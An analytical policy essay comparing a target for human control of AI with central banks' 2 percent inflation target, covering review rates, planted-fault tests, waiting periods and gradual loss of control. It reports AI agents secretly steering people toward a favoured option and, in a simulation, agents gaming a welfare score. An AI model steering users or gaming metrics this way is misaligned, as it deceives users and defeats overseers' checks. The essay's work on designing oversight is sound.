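Nobody seems to have compared a human-control target directly with the 2 percent inflation target, so the comparison here is mostly reasoning by analogy. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, comes closest, treating inflation targets as a way for a society to hold experts to account and asking whether the same method would work on a superintelligent AI system. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, borrows from banking rules instead. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* proposes a round number for the growth of AI training, modelled on the international goal of keeping global warming below 2°C.

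The 2 percent target lasted under fairly specific conditions. Governments already published a price index, and central banks could move interest rates. People who believed in the target helped to meet it. Other countries copied it, and it became harder to change as people came to rely on it. Human control of AI meets some of these conditions much better than others.

### Measuring human control

New Zealand's officials argued about mortgage costs and measurement bias in an index that already existed. Human control of AI has no comparable index. *The Human Utility Factor* (Kandasamy, 2026) surveyed 32 AI laws, standards and company policies. All of them refer to human oversight or something similar, but none defines a quantity that an auditor could calculate.

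Companies do publish figures, but each counts something different. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, estimates how much of the work done by companies' own AI agents is reviewed by staff. At OpenAI, between 0.001 and 0.01 percent of coding agents' sessions went to a person. At Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand. That implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts, of which people read about 50, or 0.0001 percent at most. Google's figure is the share of code changes that a human steers or contributes to. At 88 percent, it is almost a million times higher than Anthropic's, but this does not mean that Google has a million times more control.

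A review rate also doesn't measure whether the reviews were any good. In September 2026 a British parliamentary committee wrote that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough (Crick 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). Crick adds that reviewers need the authority and time to act on their own judgement. In one trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people's AI agents were secretly assigned an option to favour, and people chose that option 86 percent of the time.

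Central banks faced a similar choice between targeting something easy to control and something that mattered. Taylor, a member of the Bank of England's rate-setting committee, says that among the first decisions in designing a mandate is whether to target final outcomes, such as inflation, or intermediate variables, such as the money supply. A review rate resembles a money supply target because a company can hit it exactly and still let through the errors that review was meant to catch.

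Pistillo and colleagues propose a measure closer to an outcome. A company would plant known faults among its agents' work, such as a code change with a hidden back door, and count how many got past both the AI monitors and the staff. American airport security already tests screeners this way, by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto their X-ray displays. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends a similar test, along with comparing how often reviewers overrule a system with how often the system is wrong. A reviewer who never overrules a system known to make mistakes is not reviewing it properly. But a high rate of corrections doesn't prove that oversight is good, as *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out, so somebody still has to read individual cases.

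Tests with planted faults probably overstate how well reviewers perform, because reviewers are more alert when they suspect a test. A company that chooses its own faults can also choose easy ones. Price indices have comparable defects and still proved usable. But no AI company has yet published such a test of its human reviewers, so a target based on one would start without a baseline.

### Who would be responsible for hitting it

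A central bank has one main instrument, which takes up to two years to have its full effect. A company that wants more human review can hire reviewers, slow its agents down or withdraw their permissions, and see the effect the same week. This condition therefore holds better for human review at a single company than for inflation.

The will may be missing. Anthropic has reported that Claude sessions spend about 80 percent of their time waiting for human input, so a company gets faster with every approval it drops. Several experts surveyed for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) doubted that companies would halt development at a risk threshold while their competitors carried on.

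No institution can steer human control of AI across a whole economy the way a central bank steers inflation. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) observes that humanity has no defined seat of authority, no explicit objectives and no deliberately designed way of correcting course. A government can regulate firms, but it has no tool like an interest rate that would raise the human share of decisions everywhere at once. If it announced that people should make 60 percent of major corporate decisions and the result was 50 percent, it could not reasonably dismiss any official for missing the target.

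Overseers also have to be able to tell whether the target was met. Rost argues that central banks are accountable because legislators, with help from staff economists, can judge inflation for themselves. They can question the governor, read the minutes and choose somebody else next time, and if one of these checks is weak, the others still work. If overseers can't judge performance, all the checks fail together. Rost has a hypothetical superintelligence in mind, but a regulator who can't tell a real review from a token one already has a mild version of the problem.

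Colorado has dealt with this by putting the burden of proof on employers. Under rules adopted in November 2026, the state presumes that an AI system's score influenced a hiring decision if the employer looked at it beforehand. According to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), an employer who disputes this needs evidence of what else the recruiter considered, how much time they had, and whether they could overrule the score. The rules contain no percentage. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board think overall accountability matters more than the individual reviewer.

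### A target that works by being believed

The comparison is weakest on expectations. Expected inflation helps to determine actual inflation, so a central bank that people believe has less work to do. *The independence of Central Banks, a reductio ad impossibile* (2023) accordingly describes credible commitment as the modern rationale for independence. The share of decisions that people review depends on other things:

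share reviewed = reviewer hours × reviews per hour ÷ number of decisions

When people trust a central bank, it can hit its inflation target more easily the next year. Trust does not help a lender meet a target of having staff check 5 percent of its AI's loan decisions. Even if every customer is convinced that the checks happen, staff still have to do them, and the lender has to pay the same wages again the next year.

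The best argument for leaving an imperfect inflation target alone does not apply to AI control targets. Cochrane could say that inflation targets of 0, 2 or 4 percent would work about equally well, because most of the benefit comes from predictability. The same claim would be absurd for reviewing 0, 2 or 40 percent of an AI system's decisions. The level of a control target matters far more and its steadiness matters less, so changing it should also do less damage.

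Expectations would still have some effect. A freight company that expects its rivals to keep human approval is under less pressure to drop its own, and a firm that expects a rule to last will train reviewers and buy software for them. An AI system that cannot tell which of its actions people will check may behave better in all of them. But the incentives differ from the inflation case. A furniture maker who expects 2 percent inflation raises her prices by about 2 percent because it is in her interest. Even if the freight company trusted its rivals completely, it could still make money by quietly dropping its approvals, so somebody has to inspect it.

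Belief in human control can even do harm. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes "legitimacy laundering", in which formal channels for objecting to AI decisions make an institution look accountable and so help it delegate more decisions to AI. A loan applicant has no way of noticing that nobody read her file, whereas shoppers notice if inflation is 8 percent and the central bank claims it is 2.

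### Imitation and the first numbers

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November 2026, offers one example of a first number. It sets out how Anthropic, which Amodei runs, would slow the use of AI to improve AI. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it in research on making future models more capable. This is a delay rather than a share of decisions, but it is close to a human-control target because it gives people time to examine a model before it helps build the next one.

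Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks a 14-day wait is hopelessly short. He had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and now thinks Amodei is offering to slow down to 85. He supposes that six more generations of models might remain before a critical level of ability, in which case the waits would total 12 weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

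Other companies may not copy even the 14 days. A country that brought its inflation down to 2 percent benefited whatever its neighbours did, whereas a company that waits alone falls two weeks behind its competitors. This pressure tends to favour copying low numbers. Legislators are under less competitive pressure, and they do copy, as California and New York did with the federal compute threshold. The 14 days may therefore matter more as a precedent than as a delay, since a legislator looking for a precedent in 2027 will find 14 days in use and 60 to 90 days only in a proposal.

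A control target could also become hard to raise but easy to lower. Changing an inflation target in either direction draws objections, because raising it hurts lenders and lowering it hurts borrowers. Companies would object loudly to a higher review rate, because they would have to hire people and slow down. A lower rate would save them money, and most of the people it exposed to more errors would never find out.

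### The same 5 percent

In an invented example, a law requires lenders to have people review 5 percent of the decisions their AI systems make, and a proper review takes ten minutes. One lender's systems start out making 1,000 decisions a day, so its single reviewer works a little over eight hours.

| Decisions a day | Reviews required | Hours needed at ten minutes each | Time per review with one reviewer |
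|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 8.3 | 10 minutes |
| 10,000 | 500 | 83 | 1 minute |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 833 | 6 seconds |

At 100,000 decisions, the lender needs about 100 reviewers to do the job properly. If the law specifies only the percentage, the lender can also comply with one reviewer who spends six seconds on each file. Most lenders would presumably choose something in between. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) notes that review quality can fall when requests become too frequent or too rushed, so the lender might be better off with fewer, slower reviews.

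Whether 5 percent is too much or too little depends on what the reviews are for. Suppose the system gets 1 percent of decisions wrong and reviewers recognise every error they see. If they pick files at random, the chance of finding at least one error is:

chance = 1 − 0.99^(number of reviews)

If 1 percent of a lender's decisions are wrong, reviewing 50 decisions gives about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one error, and reviewing 300 gives about a 95 percent chance. A lender making 100,000 decisions a day could therefore learn that its system has a problem by reviewing 0.3 percent of them, which takes 50 hours instead of the 833 needed to review 5 percent. The 5 percent rule has become far stricter than necessary for detecting a problem, but too weak to protect individual applicants. The lender now makes 1,000 wrong decisions a day, up from 10, and 950 of them reach applicants without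 review.

The fall in the neutral real interest rate likewise weakened the 2 percent inflation target without changing the number. That fall took decades, but a successful lender could go from 1,000 to 100,000 decisions a day within a year.

A better rule would probably combine several requirements. *AI Assurance* (2026) recommends reviewing a representative sample of all outputs and also sending a person every case in which an automated score falls below a set confidence level. The law could add a minimum time per review. Even with these requirements, there could be more cases than people can review. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that sets off 5,000 flags at a company whose staff review about 50 a week. At that rate, clearing the flags would take nearly two years. The staff would no doubt work faster in an emergency, but probably not fast enough to clear them in a week.

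### Interim steps, reasons and review dates

Canada's 2 percent target began as a step towards a lower rate and became permanent. People who set a control target and mean to go further should say so, as Amodei does when he calls the 14 days "a first small step" and an experiment. Canada's government and central bank had said so too, but they took only the steps they had dated, all of them, and never the undated step to a lower rate. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's waiting period could grow over time, which sounds more like Canada's undated step. A schedule of 14 days now, 30 in mid-2027 and 60 in 2028 would be harder to forget.

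A schedule fixes later numbers before anybody knows whether the first one helped. But if officials label the first target interim without giving a schedule, firms may put off hiring reviewers until they know the final figure. The schedule seems the smaller risk, since officials can revise it in public.

The reasons for the number should also be written down. New Zealand's officials still disagree about how Douglas's range of 0 to 1 percent became 0 to 2 percent. If the lender's regulator had written "5 percent, assuming 1,000 decisions and one reviewer", a successor would see what had changed. Yet people sometimes agree on a number only because nobody asks them why. In 1996 the Fed's members accepted 2 percent for different reasons. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* deliberately gives no justification for its figure and leaves open how to measure it, so that people with different motives can support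 it. A sensible compromise is to record the arithmetic and the assumptions but let people disagree about the ultimate purpose.

That proposal also has a fixed starting date, which removes a reason to stall. It would let the largest training runs grow by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, or 58 percent, from their 2022 level. Actual growth was about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, so runs were roughly tripling annually. If the limit had started from the level on the day of agreement, each year of delay would have doubled the size it allowed, and anybody who wanted a looser limit could have got one by stalling. A target for human control has the same problem. According to Anthropic, the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. A rule to preserve the current human share would have been about 25 points weaker if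 the company had adopted it in August instead of February.

At that speed, Canada's five-year reviews would be far too slow. Mehta, who expects a fixed reporting scheme to "calcify", proposes a review at least once a year and a faster route for emergencies. The reviews have to cover the number itself, which Canada's no longer did by 2026. Frequent reviews make planning harder and give lobbyists a known date to prepare for. Mehta notes that American rules for designating financial firms as systemically important grew stricter in 2023, and that a 2026 proposal would partly reverse this. Still, central bankers say they keep their number out of reviews mainly for fear of unsettling expectations, and that is less of a concern for a review rate because few expectations depend on it.

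### Ranges and evidence

A range suits inflation because a central bank cannot hit an exact rate. A company needs a range less because it can set the share of decisions it reviews almost exactly. If it is free to review between 3 and 7 percent, it will review 3 percent because that costs least. New Zealand's inflation kept settling in the upper half of its range for years, and a company's incentive to stay at the low end of a review range would be stronger than whatever kept inflation high in its range. A minimum is therefore a more honest way to state the review target.

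Ranges make more sense for measures that can be either too low or too high. If reviewers overturn none of a system's decisions, the reviewers may not be reading them. If they overturn a third, either the system or the reviewers are performing badly. A regulator could treat a rate outside the range as a reason to investigate, without assuming that every rate inside it is acceptable.

Deciding in advance what evidence would change the number makes it harder to choose a convenient answer first and justify it afterwards. The law in the example might double the minimum review time if reviewers missed more than a fifth of planted faults two quarters running. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) lists preventing motivated reasoning among the advantages of setting thresholds for acceptable risk. The main objections it gives are that AI risks are extremely hard to estimate and that a threshold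 rewards companies for producing low estimates. It concludes that such thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them.

Proposals to tie the inflation target to the neutral rate ran into the same trouble, because economists could not agree on what that rate was. People can at least measure the miss rate on planted faults, though an outside tester would have to plant them. The trigger should probably start a review of the target instead of changing it automatically.

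### Making the number harder to lower

This flexibility is dangerous because a company that finds reviewers expensive will argue at each review for cutting the requirement, and a government worried about foreign competition may agree. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024) gives the example of a developer that argues for a higher death toll in the definition of a catastrophe so that its system falls into a lower risk class. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) warns that without democratically chosen thresholds, the people who build AI end up deciding how much risk everyone else should bear.

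One answer is to make lowering the number harder than raising it. For example, a regulator might need only an ordinary consultation to raise a review requirement, but published results from outside testers, a year's notice and a vote in the legislature to lower it. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) suggests sunset clauses on AI decision-making authority. If nobody renewed a system's permission to decide something, the permission would lapse and the decision would return to people.

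The strongest objection is that lowering the number will sometimes be right. At the lender with 5,000 reviews a day, a system that errs 1 percent of the time gives reviewers at most 50 errors to correct. If tired reviewers also wrongly overturn 2 percent of the sound decisions, they create 99 new errors, and applicants would be better off without the reviews. A year's delay in lowering the number would prolong the harm. Officials who know they will struggle to lower the number later may also set it too low at the start.

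Companies can also weaken a requirement without changing its number. A lender that must have people review some of its loan decisions could cut the time per review, or count a batch of 100 small loans as one decision. The definition of "decision" could matter even more than the choice of price index does for an inflation target, so any safeguard against lowering the number would have to cover the definitions too. Even then, a legislature could repeal the whole arrangement. At most, a rule like this can make a government cut human control openly, which is roughly what New Zealand's 1989 Act did for control of inflation.

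### A rough number now, or a better one later?

The case for setting a target early is that a loss of human control may be hard to notice and hard to reverse. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small reductions in human control might go unnoticed until people had already ceded authority. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* proposes that, past some point, rebuilding lost expertise would take so many resources that institutions would no longer try. Time may also be short, since Pistillo and colleagues report that leading AI companies expect to hand over all their AI research and development to AI agents between 2027 and 2028. New Zealand began targeting inflation with almost no evidence of how interest rates affected it, and learned by comparing results with the target.

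People who would rather wait can point out that nobody has agreed what to measure. The same paper on arms control calls for research to formally define the gradual loss of human control, even within the military. A bad measure can be worse than none. Kandasamy built a single score for how well people fare under automation, and ran a simulation in which AI agents learned to maximise it. The agents found a solution that scored well but defeated the purpose, with a lot of automation and little redistribution. Some of the experts consulted for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* feared that thresholds would turn into box-ticking. The survey of economists about inflation targets suggests that a poor number may also be hard to get rid of.

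New Zealand's example is weaker support for acting early than it looks, because its government had a price index, a central bank with a policy tool, and the prospect that announcing a target would help lower inflation. But waiting was also safer for New Zealand, which could still bring inflation down after 15 bad years. A company whose staff no longer understand its research may not be able to fix the problem so late.

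The two sides disagree less about narrow measures. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, its monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began looking into it three minutes later, and the run stopped two and a half hours after that. Anyone can time such a response, so a company could adopt a limit of, say, one hour now and tighten it later. A list of decisions that only people may take, such as releasing a model or weakening its monitoring, needs no percentage. The case for waiting is much stronger for a single figure covering a whole company or country, because people would first have to agree on what counts as a decision.
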